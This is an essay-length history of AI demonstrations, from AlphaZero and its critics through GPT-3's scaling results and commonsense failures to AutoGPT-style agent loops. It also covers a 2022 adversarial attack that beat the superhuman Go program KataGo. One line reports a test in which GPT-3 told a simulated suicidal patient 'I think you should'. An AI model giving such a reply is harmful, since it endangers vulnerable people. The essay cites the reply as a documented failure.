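Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind first described AlphaZero in a 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They published a second paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science* a year later. AlphaZero played chess against Stockfish and shogi against Elmo, both champion programs, and Go against AlphaGo Zero.

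| Game | Training time | Match in the 2017 preprint | Match in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | Won 91.2% |
| Go | 13 days | 60 wins, 40 losses | Won 61% |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, a figure that made headlines. But it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) to generate games during those hours, and a single chip would have needed more than two years. The full chess run took 44 million games, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day. AlphaZero therefore had the same poor sample efficiency as TD-Gammon and DQN.

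Chess professionals were impressed, though some doubted that the match was fair. *AlphaZero Chess*, by Doggers, collected reactions that week. Sergey Karjakin said he would pay perhaps $100,000 for access. Hikaru Nakamura gave the result little credibility because he believed AlphaZero had used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. He was mistaken, since AlphaZero used thousands of chips for training but played the match on one machine with four TPUs, against a Stockfish that had 64 processor threads.

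Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, had better objections. The match allowed a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its methods for spending extra time at critical moments. The match also used a year-old version of Stockfish, with too little memory for the number of threads. Romstad predicted that normal conditions would produce many more draws.

The 2018 match gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in its championship win. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. AlphaZero's lead shrank from about 100 Elo points to about 50, so the original conditions had exaggerated the margin. But AlphaZero still won clearly. It also beat a newer Stockfish, a version with a strong opening book, and the champion version when AlphaZero had only a tenth of the thinking time.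 No match could make the hardware equal, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs. DeepMind never released AlphaZero for others to test.

### How much was built in?

DeepMind described its programs as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats intelligence as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, a board-shaped input, a convolutional network and a tree search. DQN, which had neither rules nor search, was closer to a blank slate.

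Marcus accepted that AlphaZero worked but objected to the suggestion that the same machinery would solve other hard problems. He thought the evidence covered only games like chess, with two opposing players, no chance and no hidden information. He expected that even a system that played both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either DQN or AlphaZero had. He also doubted that AlphaZero could play on a different board size without retraining.

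DeepMind's next program, MuZero, tested part of this in 2019. MuZero learns a model that predicts rewards, good moves and likely results several moves ahead, and it searches inside that model instead of using the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and set a new record on the standard set of 57 Atari games. It therefore didn't need the rules, although it was still given the legal moves in the current position. MuZero kept tree search and convolution and added the learned model, so Marcus could still be considered right about Atari if we count components. He was wrong about board sizes, at least as a general limit, since the later Go program KataGo plays on many sizes with one network.

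His doubts about games with hidden information held up better. In 2019 DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, reached the top league of human players, but it first learned by imitating human games and used no tree search.

### The Yudkowsky–Hanson exchange

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had debated whether a single AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected progress to be gradual and spread across many organisations, because useful systems need many components and a lot of specialised knowledge.

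In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had become stronger without centuries of human Go knowledge, and its design was simpler than its predecessor's. In about two years, one laboratory had taken computer Go from never having beaten a professional to being far better than all of them. He agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

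Hanson replied that people had long been inventing simple, general tools with superhuman performance on particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and saw no reason to think it was close to the last one needed. He argued that most software solves problems through complicated combinations of tools, so evidence about broad AI would have to come from broad systems. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

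Hanson was right that one game-playing method was weak evidence about the whole economy. His estimate of "centuries" now looks much too long, and the most capable systems of 2026 have fairly simple core designs, as Yudkowsky expected. But those systems learned from enormous amounts of human writing. AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge because the rules of Go contain everything a player needs, and no such set of rules exists for medicine or law. DeepMind's lead in Go was short, so the case gives little support to the idea that one laboratory could leave all others behind.

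### Computing power and "The Bitter Lesson"

Other researchers ignored the design and looked at how much computation training took. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* compared well-known systems on this measure. AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months, or grown more than tenfold a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the rate "astoundingly fast" and asked what would happen if it continued.

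That rate of growth could not continue for long, since a few more years would have multiplied the cost of the largest runs by thousands. The research group Epoch AI later estimated a doubling time of about six months for deep learning systems in general and treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier. Computation also measures an input rather than a result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimated that AlphaZero, a year later, needed only an eighth as much computation to reach AlphaGo Zero's level. Still, OpenAI had noticed that laboratories were now willing to spend far more on a single experiment, which much of the commentary on Go had missed. Within a few years, laboratories were spending that money on language models.

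In March 2019 Richard Sutton argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that over 70 years of AI research, methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His first examples were chess and Go. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then levels off. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people were still contributing their ingenuity, but in other places, such as the design of convolutional networks.

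The later history of game programs supports both of them. Romstad had suggested in 2017 that volunteers might pool their computers to build an open version of AlphaZero. Volunteers did so, and in 2019 their program, Leela Chess Zero, beat Stockfish in the final of the main computer chess championship. Stockfish's developers then added a small neural network while keeping its conventional search, and Stockfish returned to the top. By 2024 they had removed all of its hand-written evaluation, much as Sutton would have predicted.

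Facebook's ELF OpenGo needed about 2,000 graphics processors to reproduce DeepMind's results in Go. KataGo, mainly the work of one programmer, David Wu, overtook it in 19 days with fewer than 30. Some of this gain in efficiency came from techniques that would work in any game, and some from knowledge about Go. For example, KataGo was trained to predict which player would own each point at the end of the game, an idea that Schraudolph and colleagues had used in the 1990s. Building in knowledge was no longer necessary for superhuman play, but it could still greatly reduce the computation needed.

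### Amateurs beat superhuman programs

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker easily. The attacker's main strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

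Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program in early 2023 without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs. KataGo's developers added examples of it to the program's training, but researchers later trained new attackers that beat the improved versions. More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness.

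Tesauro had warned that self-play could leave flaws like this one undiscovered. Noise and search had made such flaws rare enough for AlphaZero's successors to beat every human who played normally, but had not eliminated the flaws. Nobody outside DeepMind could try the attack on AlphaZero, but it was probably vulnerable too, because the attack worked on many programs of similar design.

### From board games to checkable answers

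AlphaZero's approach needs a situation that a computer can simulate and a result it can score. Outside games, mathematics and programming fit best, because a program can check a final answer, run the code or verify each step of a proof. In 2022, DeepMind used a version of AlphaZero to find faster ways to multiply matrices, by turning the search for an algorithm into a single-player game.

Language models followed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained a similar method in January 2025. Its model R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program checked them. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct solutions score 0.75 above average and the rest 0.25 below. Training makes solutions that score above average more likely and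 those below average less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero was only partly deserved, because although this stage of training used no human solutions, the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text. DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's tree search but abandoned it, because a text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess, and it was hard to train a good value function for unfinished reasoning. Like AlphaZero, the model still learned from its own attempts, using a reliable score.

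DeepMind's AlphaProof kept more of the original design. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and search, and wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which is silver-medal level. However, people first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the programs took days to solve some of them. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal level working in ordinary English and within the contest's time limit. In September 2026, the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Companies publish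 too little about how they train such models for outsiders to tell how much of this progress came from reinforcement learning.

These results also answer Karnofsky's objection about simulating the whole world. The model learned from text much of what a simulation would have had to teach it, and a checker for a limited set of problems was then enough to improve its reasoning. His objection still applies where nobody can check the answer quickly, as in running a company or setting policy.

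### Scoring the reactions

AlphaZero's result was real, and open-source programs confirmed that its method worked. Critics rightly objected to the conditions of the 2017 match, but better conditions would not have reversed the outcome. Programs of this kind can still lose to amateurs who know their blind spots, so the term "superhuman" needs a qualification.

AlphaZero benefited from more computation, both in training and during play. OpenAI and Sutton drew the most useful conclusion from this, though neither could have known from games alone that more computation would also help with language.

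*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. DeepMind's own claims were mostly measured. In *AlphaZero*, a post accompanying the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggested that the method might master any game without hidden information, and admitted that AI systems often failed when a task changed slightly. MuZero soon went further than they had suggested. Marcus was right that AlphaZero alone gave little reason to expect success in language or everyday reasoning, where success depended on a different kind of learning. Anyone who concluded that the method would stay confined to games underestimated it, because mathematics and programming also offer unlimited practice and reliable scores.

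When researchers misjudged timing, they mostly expected progress to come later than it did. Specialists expected a Go champion around 2024 and got one in 2016, and Hanson's estimate of centuries looks even less accurate. But o1 came nearly seven years after AlphaZero, and hardly anyone in 2017 said in print that AlphaZero's approach would matter most in language models.

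## GPT-3, 2020: a text predictor that picks up tasks from examples

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, is a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. It took no actions and received no rewards, so by itself it was not an agent. But the same trained model could translate, answer trivia questions, add numbers and write news stories when users described the task in ordinary words or gave a few examples. The methods behind TD-Gammon, MC-AIXI, DQN and AlphaZero were also general, but they required new training for each task. From 2023, programmers built agents around GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, by repeatedly prompting it for the next action.

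### Predicting the next word

GPT-3 works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes in up to 2,048 tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the right answer is whatever came next in the original text, so nobody has to label anything. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to bring the average loss down.

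GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. It trained on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,600 years to read that much, so GPT-3 learned as inefficiently as the game-playing programs did.

To write something, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token.

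### Learning a task from the prompt

A text predictor can do a task whenever the right answer is also the likeliest continuation. Suppose the prompt, meaning the text a user supplies, is:

```
h.o!u/s e = house
r!i.v/e-r = river
c/a!n.d l!e =
```

The obvious continuation is "candle". The prompt contains no instruction to remove stray symbols, and the model's weights do not change. The two solved examples influence the answer only because they are part of the input, and have no effect on the next prompt.

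Researchers had usually taught a language model a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples and produced a separate set of weights for each task. GPT-3 could instead pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot learning. With a single example it is called one-shot, and with only an instruction, zero-shot. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could recover 10,000 words that had symbols inserted in them. It recovered 8% from an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% after 100 examples.

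"Learning" may be too strong a word, because Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training data. They thought learning was more likely for unscrambling words, since such puzzles are unlikely to appear often on the web, but they could not confirm it.

### What a tenfold larger model should do

OpenAI had reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. Four months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its size, its training data or the computation behind it grows. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's width or depth hardly mattered. When data is plentiful, the law for a model with N weights is

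L(N) = (N₀ / N)ᵅ

with N₀ about 8.8 × 10¹³ and α about 0.076. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10 to the power −0.076, or 0.84. For example, the formula gives a loss of 2.33 for 1.3 billion weights and 1.96 for 13 billion. In terms of probability, the larger model typically gives the correct token about 14%, compared with 10% for the smaller one. Each further 16% reduction takes another tenfold increase in size.

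The same work included advice on how to spend a computing budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as growing model size as the 0.73 power of computation and data only as the 0.27 power. Someone with ten times the computation should therefore train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, but DeepMind showed in 2022 that it was wrong and that size and data should grow about equally. DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on more than four times as much text as GPT-3, outperformed it.

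### Results at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on the same number of tokens. The loss stayed close to the trend Kaplan and colleagues had predicted as computation grew by another two orders of magnitude. Numerical predictions that came true are rare in the history of these demonstrations.

The formula predicts the loss but not what a model will be able to do. Going from 13 billion weights to 175 billion should lower the loss by about 18%. The effect on arithmetic, with a few solved problems in the prompt, was far larger:

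| Task | 13 billion weights | 175 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | About half correct | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | About half correct | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | Under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | Under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | Under 10% | 25–26% |
| Two-digit multiplication | Under 10% | 29.2% |

Memorised sums cannot explain much of this. When the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, they found only 17. The model often went wrong by failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

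On established benchmarks, the results ranged from record-breaking to no better than guessing:

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Conversational questions about a passage (CoQA) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Eight varied language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| High-school reading exams (RACE) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
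| Dialogue-style questions about a passage (QuAC) | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

Random guessing would score 50% on WiC. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings without success, and noticed that GPT-3 tended to do badly whenever it had to compare two sentences. Another such test, ANLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. All seven smaller models scored at about chance, but in the hardest round the largest model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best earlier system. That was still a poor result for GPT-3, but it might have been the most important number in the paper for anyone trying to predict GPT-4.

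The paper also tested whether people could distinguish 200-word news stories written by GPT-3 from real ones. About 80 Americans judged the stories from each size of GPT-3. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest and 52% with the largest, while guessing would give 50%.

GPT-3's training text came from the web, so it could have contained some of the test questions. The researchers tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They estimated that the remaining questions had little effect on most scores, and they marked or withheld the doubtful scores.

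### Reactions to GPT-3 itself

The first readers had only the paper, and some were unimpressed. In late May, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who had used GPT-2 enthusiastically, called it "a disappointing paper" and GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2", which accurately described the model's design.

Opinion shifted in July, when OpenAI let selected people try the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* quoted a developer who said that using it felt "like seeing the future", though the headline also called the system "completely mindless". After a week with the model, the independent writer Gwern Branwen reported in *GPT-3* that talking to it was "uncannily" like talking to a person and that it handled parody and abstraction in ways GPT-2 never had. Gwern also noticed that some of its failures arose because it receives text as tokens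 instead of letters, which makes spelling and rhyme unnecessarily hard. This may be why GPT-3 could unscramble some words but almost never reverse one.

On 19 July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the hype was "way too much". He said GPT-3 still had serious weaknesses and made silly mistakes, and called it a very early glimpse of what AI would become. His caution is somewhat credible because he had a product to sell, although predicting better AI also suited the company.

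On 30 July the philosophy site Daily Nous published short essays about GPT-3 by nine philosophers. David Chalmers thought it one of the most important AI systems ever made. He did not consider it much of an agent, since it had no apparent goals beyond completing text, and compared it to a chameleon that could take the shape of many agents. Shannon Vallor argued that no single clever output can amount to understanding, which is a sustained labour of building and repairing a picture of the world. In September another philosopher, Raphaël Millière, published *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) in Nautilus, connecting GPT-3 with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth.

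In October, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that some people had completely unrealistic expectations of such models. He pointed to a test by the health company Nabla in which a simulated patient asked whether to commit suicide and GPT-3 replied, "I think you should." Marcus later quoted the test in *What does it mean when an AI fails*.

The criticism's most famous phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a March 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. It argues that a language model strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other problems, including the energy used in training, prejudice in web text, and datasets too large to document.

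### Grape juice and a bathing suit

The most concrete criticism appeared on 22 August 2020. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, asked whether GPT-3 was an important step towards general AI and answered that they doubted it. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who studies common sense. They gave GPT-3 the openings of little stories and published six bad continuations:

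- Someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, drinks it and dies.
- Someone who needs to get a wide table through a doorway saws the door in half and removes the top.
- A lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit.
- Asked where the clothes are that they left at the dry cleaner's, the narrator says they have a lot of clothes.
- Janet hears that Jack already has a top, and says she will buy him a top.
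- Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the story wanders off to the founding of a cremation association.

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more". They knew rewording could help, because GPT-3 correctly called the drink safe when they presented the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. But a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell which wording will produce it, so Marcus and Davis thought nobody should rely on the system.

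OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran the tests. They published all 157 results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be hard and had dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 handled well.

The full list also shows how much depended on chance. The colleague ran most prompts twice, once at temperature zero and once with some randomness. In the second run of the table story, GPT-3 took the table apart, and in the other run of the lemonade story, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. Marcus and Davis counted both as successes, but the article printed only the failures. The successes weaken the claim that GPT-3 had no grasp of such situations at all, though the complaint about reliability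 still holds, since a system that fails on every second attempt is unreliable.

### Predictions about larger models

Almost everyone agreed that GPT-3 made absurd mistakes. They disagreed about whether a larger version would stop making them.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun on 28 May 2020, Gwern argued that larger models would keep improving. The hypothesis is that simple learning algorithms produce intelligence when they have enough computation and varied enough experience, so many missing abilities should appear as models grow, without special design. Gwern had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion weights and was surprised that they had not. There was also plenty of room to continue, because GPT-3 had used only about twice the estimated computation of AlphaGo Zero, and its cost of a few million dollars was small for a government or large company.

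Gwern also suggested why predicting text might lead to reasoning. A small model can lower its loss by memorising common phrases and a few sums. But the training text contains too many different sums to memorise, and a general procedure for addition takes up less of the network than a table of answers, so a model with enough data and weights learns the procedure. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic performance was consistent with this explanation but did not prove it.

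Some specialists shared part of this optimism. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop held in October 2020, says participants found it remarkable that the new abilities came from scale alone. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

Marcus and Davis, by contrast, thought that a hundredfold increase in data since GPT-2 had helped "only a bit", and that more data would make the model more fluent but not trustworthy. (The hundredfold increase was in the number of weights, while the text had grown about fourteenfold, from 40 to 570 gigabytes.) LeCun compared scaling up language models to trying to reach the moon by building high-altitude planes. The planes might break altitude records, but getting to the moon would require something completely different.

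In late 2021, nostalgebraist predicted more specifically in *larger language models may disappoint you* that people would make wonderful things with GPT-3's successors, but that these models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would sound more as if they were reasoning, with little result. Nostalgebraist thought they might one day become parts of a general AI.

### Rerunning the failures

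The published failures were an obvious test for newer models. Marcus had given GPT-2 a similar set of prompts in January 2020, and *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* tried them on GPT-3 when it came out. GPT-3 handled all of them well, but it had been told to answer as the physicist Stephen Hawking, which may have helped.

By early 2022, OpenAI's public version of GPT-3 had changed. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reported that a question about a meaningless correlation, which had once produced confident nonsense, now got the same sensible answer every time. The author wondered whether OpenAI was fixing known failures by hand. OpenAI had trained newer versions on answers that people had written or rated highly, which can improve replies generally even if no one targets a particular question.

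In June 2022 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander ran both sets of prompts on the newest version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, he counted between five and seven correct answers to the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half out of six for the GPT-3 failures. The new continuation of the table prompt removed the table's legs instead of the top half of the door. The lawyer still wore the bathing suit, but the continuation acknowledged that this was not normal court attire. Alexander also tried a similar prompt for each of the GPT-2 failures, to check that OpenAI had not just added the published examples to the training data.

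Within days Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole set:

| Version | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Some answers had become worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that if six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven, but the 2022 version answered five. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only the failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration.

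The objection is serious. If a model answers half of its prompts correctly at random, half of its failures will become successes on a second try, even if the model hasn't improved. Two of Alexander's four clear successes were the table and the lemonade, which the original GPT-3 also got right in one of its two runs. But the grading in the full rerun was strict. One answer about soup without a spoon failed only because it suggested asking for a fork if the restaurant had no spoons. Davis and Marcus themselves found the new version much less likely to say something bizarre.

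Neither test isolated the effect of model size. Alexander called the 2022 version bigger, but OpenAI never said it was, and the extra training on good answers may account for most of the change.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post correctly. By then the prompts had been on the web for up to three years, and one commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained on them. Another replied that the web mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, which a model that only repeated its training data would have reproduced. A third reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. The result therefore probably reflects real improvement, although 15 famous prompts are a poor sample. Nobody seems to have published another rerun of the full set. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests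 up to July 2025, but the later ones cover mathematics, poetic metre and pictures of bicycles with labelled parts.

### Alexander and Marcus on what the failures meant

Alexander saw a cycle in which a critic finds trivial tasks that a model fails, says that they require true intelligence, and then finds harder ones when the next model succeeds. He argued that no particular failure had turned out to be a permanent limit, though he did not think this proved Marcus wrong about human-like intelligence.

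Marcus accepted that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought they still had no internal model of the world, so fixing individual examples did not help. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he wrote that their real disagreement was about what a world model is. Marcus treated it as a separate ability that someone would have to build in. Alexander suspected that it was a deeper kind of pattern-matching that a network develops as it grows, and gave this a probability of close to 50%. He had also asked a five-year-old the same questions. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%, yet nobody would conclude that the child lacked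 a component that adults have.

Unlike most people in this debate, Alexander gave probabilities. He was 66% confident that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and perhaps do better than a ten-year-old. He was 90% confident that the first general AI would develop from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, but only 40% confident that it would need no further major change of approach.

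Marcus would have won his bet. Commenters on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* soon found that GPT-4 could misidentify the third word of a sentence. But he had asked only for "lots of examples of failures", so even a large improvement could not have counted against him. A fixed set of unpublished questions with a target score would have tested both views more fairly.

### Which objections survive in 2026

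The claim that these systems learn only word correlations has failed to predict what they can do. Such a system should not be able to produce new mathematics that a computer can check, as AI agents did with the Navier–Stokes problem. One can still deny that the models understand anything, as Vallor and *Stochastic Parrots* would, but that denial now depends on what "understanding" and "meaning" are, and no longer predicts which tasks a model will fail. nostalgebraist also wrongly forecast that GPT-3's successors would be no smarter.

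The complaint about reliability still holds in a weaker form. The best models of 2026 rarely fail everyday questions like those about the table and the lemonade, but they are less dependable when they have to answer every rewording of a question correctly. Users still cannot predict which question will cause an error. Marcus (2025) called the arrival of GPT-5 "underwhelming" that August, and he was right that the errors had not ended, but progress continued.

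It is harder to settle whether scale alone was enough, because developers also added human ratings, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, images, and tools such as search engines. LeCun and Marcus can fairly say that predicting more text was not sufficient. But developers did not add the built-in symbolic reasoning that Marcus recommended, and the models still get most of their knowledge from next-word prediction. The warnings in *Stochastic Parrots* about energy use and undocumented training data had little to do with how capable the models would become, and they still apply.

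### Verdict

GPT-3's results were real. Other companies built comparable models within two years, and the test questions that leaked into its training data probably affected only a few scores. People who called it unreliable in 2020 were also right, and anyone who wanted to use it for medical advice was overreacting.

GPT-3 had better scaling evidence than any earlier demonstration. TD-Gammon's evidence covered a fourfold increase in hidden units, while OpenAI had eight models spanning a 1,400-fold range in size and a formula, published in advance, for how text prediction improves with size. This gave researchers good reason to expect larger models to predict text better. The evidence that larger models would also reason better was weaker, but the results on arithmetic and ANLI supported that expectation, and critics who thought little had changed since GPT-2 gave those results too little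 weight.

GPT-3 handled a wider range of new tasks than any of the game-playing programs, as long as the task fitted into a page or two of text. The GPT-3 paper did not test whether the model could carry out a long series of actions, so Chalmers's idea of a chameleon that could become many agents was an educated guess in 2020.

Even the enthusiasts were in some respects too cautious about timing. In 2020 Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, in May 2022, Gwern still expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals hurried to follow. Gwern has since called this the most important of the failed predictions, and says nobody at OpenAI foresaw how popular a slightly improved model with a convenient website would be.

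## AutoGPT and its kind, 2023 to 2025: language models run in a loop

AutoGPT is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then carries out the answer. Toran Bruce Richards, a company founder based in Edinburgh (Fortune, 2023), released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Three days later Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released a similar program called BabyAGI, which had only 105 lines of working code. Both were scaffolds, programs that give a language model tools, memory and a loop for taking repeated steps. Neither trained a model, so nearly all the skill had to come from GPT-4.

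### From a goal to a next step

GPT-4 only produces text, and the scaffold turns that text into actions:

1. **Goal.** The user types what they want.
2. **Plan.** The scaffold sends the goal to the model and asks for a list of tasks.
3. **Tool call.** The model picks a task and names a command, such as a web search, which the scaffold runs.
4. **Result.** The scaffold puts the search results, or an error message, into the next prompt.
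5. **Memory.** The scaffold also saves the result outside the model, because a prompt has limited room, and later retrieves whatever seems relevant.
6. **Next step.** The model updates the list and the loop returns to step 3, until the model declares the goal met or the user stops it.

Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* that BabyAGI used separate prompts for carrying out a task, creating new tasks and putting them in order. AutoGPT printed the model's reasoning at each turn. In *Auto-GPT*, Corin (2023) gave it a question about investing, and AutoGPT printed on the first turn that it needed to know the state of the financial market and would start with a Google search.

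Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) uses the example of a seven-day meal plan. GPT-4 might list three tasks: research healthy meal plans, plan the week's meals, and write the recipes to a file. The scaffold starts the first task, the model requests a web search, and the results go into memory. The model should then cross off the research and start planning meals, but runs often went wrong at this step. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing its first task instead of moving on to the second. In the meal plan example, it would keep refining its search and never plan the meals. AutoGPT's users had the same problem and often blamed its memory. If the record of a finished task no longer fits in the prompt and the scaffold fails to retrieve it, the model has no information showing that the task is done.

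### Twenty steps at 95%

Long tasks are hard even for an agent that rarely makes mistakes, if every mistake is fatal. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Steps in the task | 95% success per step | 99% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 92% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

Even an easy task can take eight steps. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a test for AI assistants, records how a person found the number of patients in a clinical trial on acne. The search took eight steps and eight minutes, mostly spent clicking through a government website, and the question belongs to the easiest of the test's three levels. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *GAIA*, argued similarly about text in 2023, saying that if every token has some chance of leading the answer astray, the chance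 of a good answer falls exponentially with its length.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes an agent can't correct its mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but notices and fixes four out of five of them, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. GPT-4 could sometimes correct its own mistakes in 2023. When asked about the colour of the object that hides James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*, a version with a web browser first searched for "object color", then searched for "parachute color" and got the answer, orange and white.

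But repair was unreliable, and mistakes were not independent either, since a model that has misunderstood its task may misunderstand it again on every retry. Repair also requires some sign that a step failed, such as a program crashing, and a mediocre meal plan gives no such sign.

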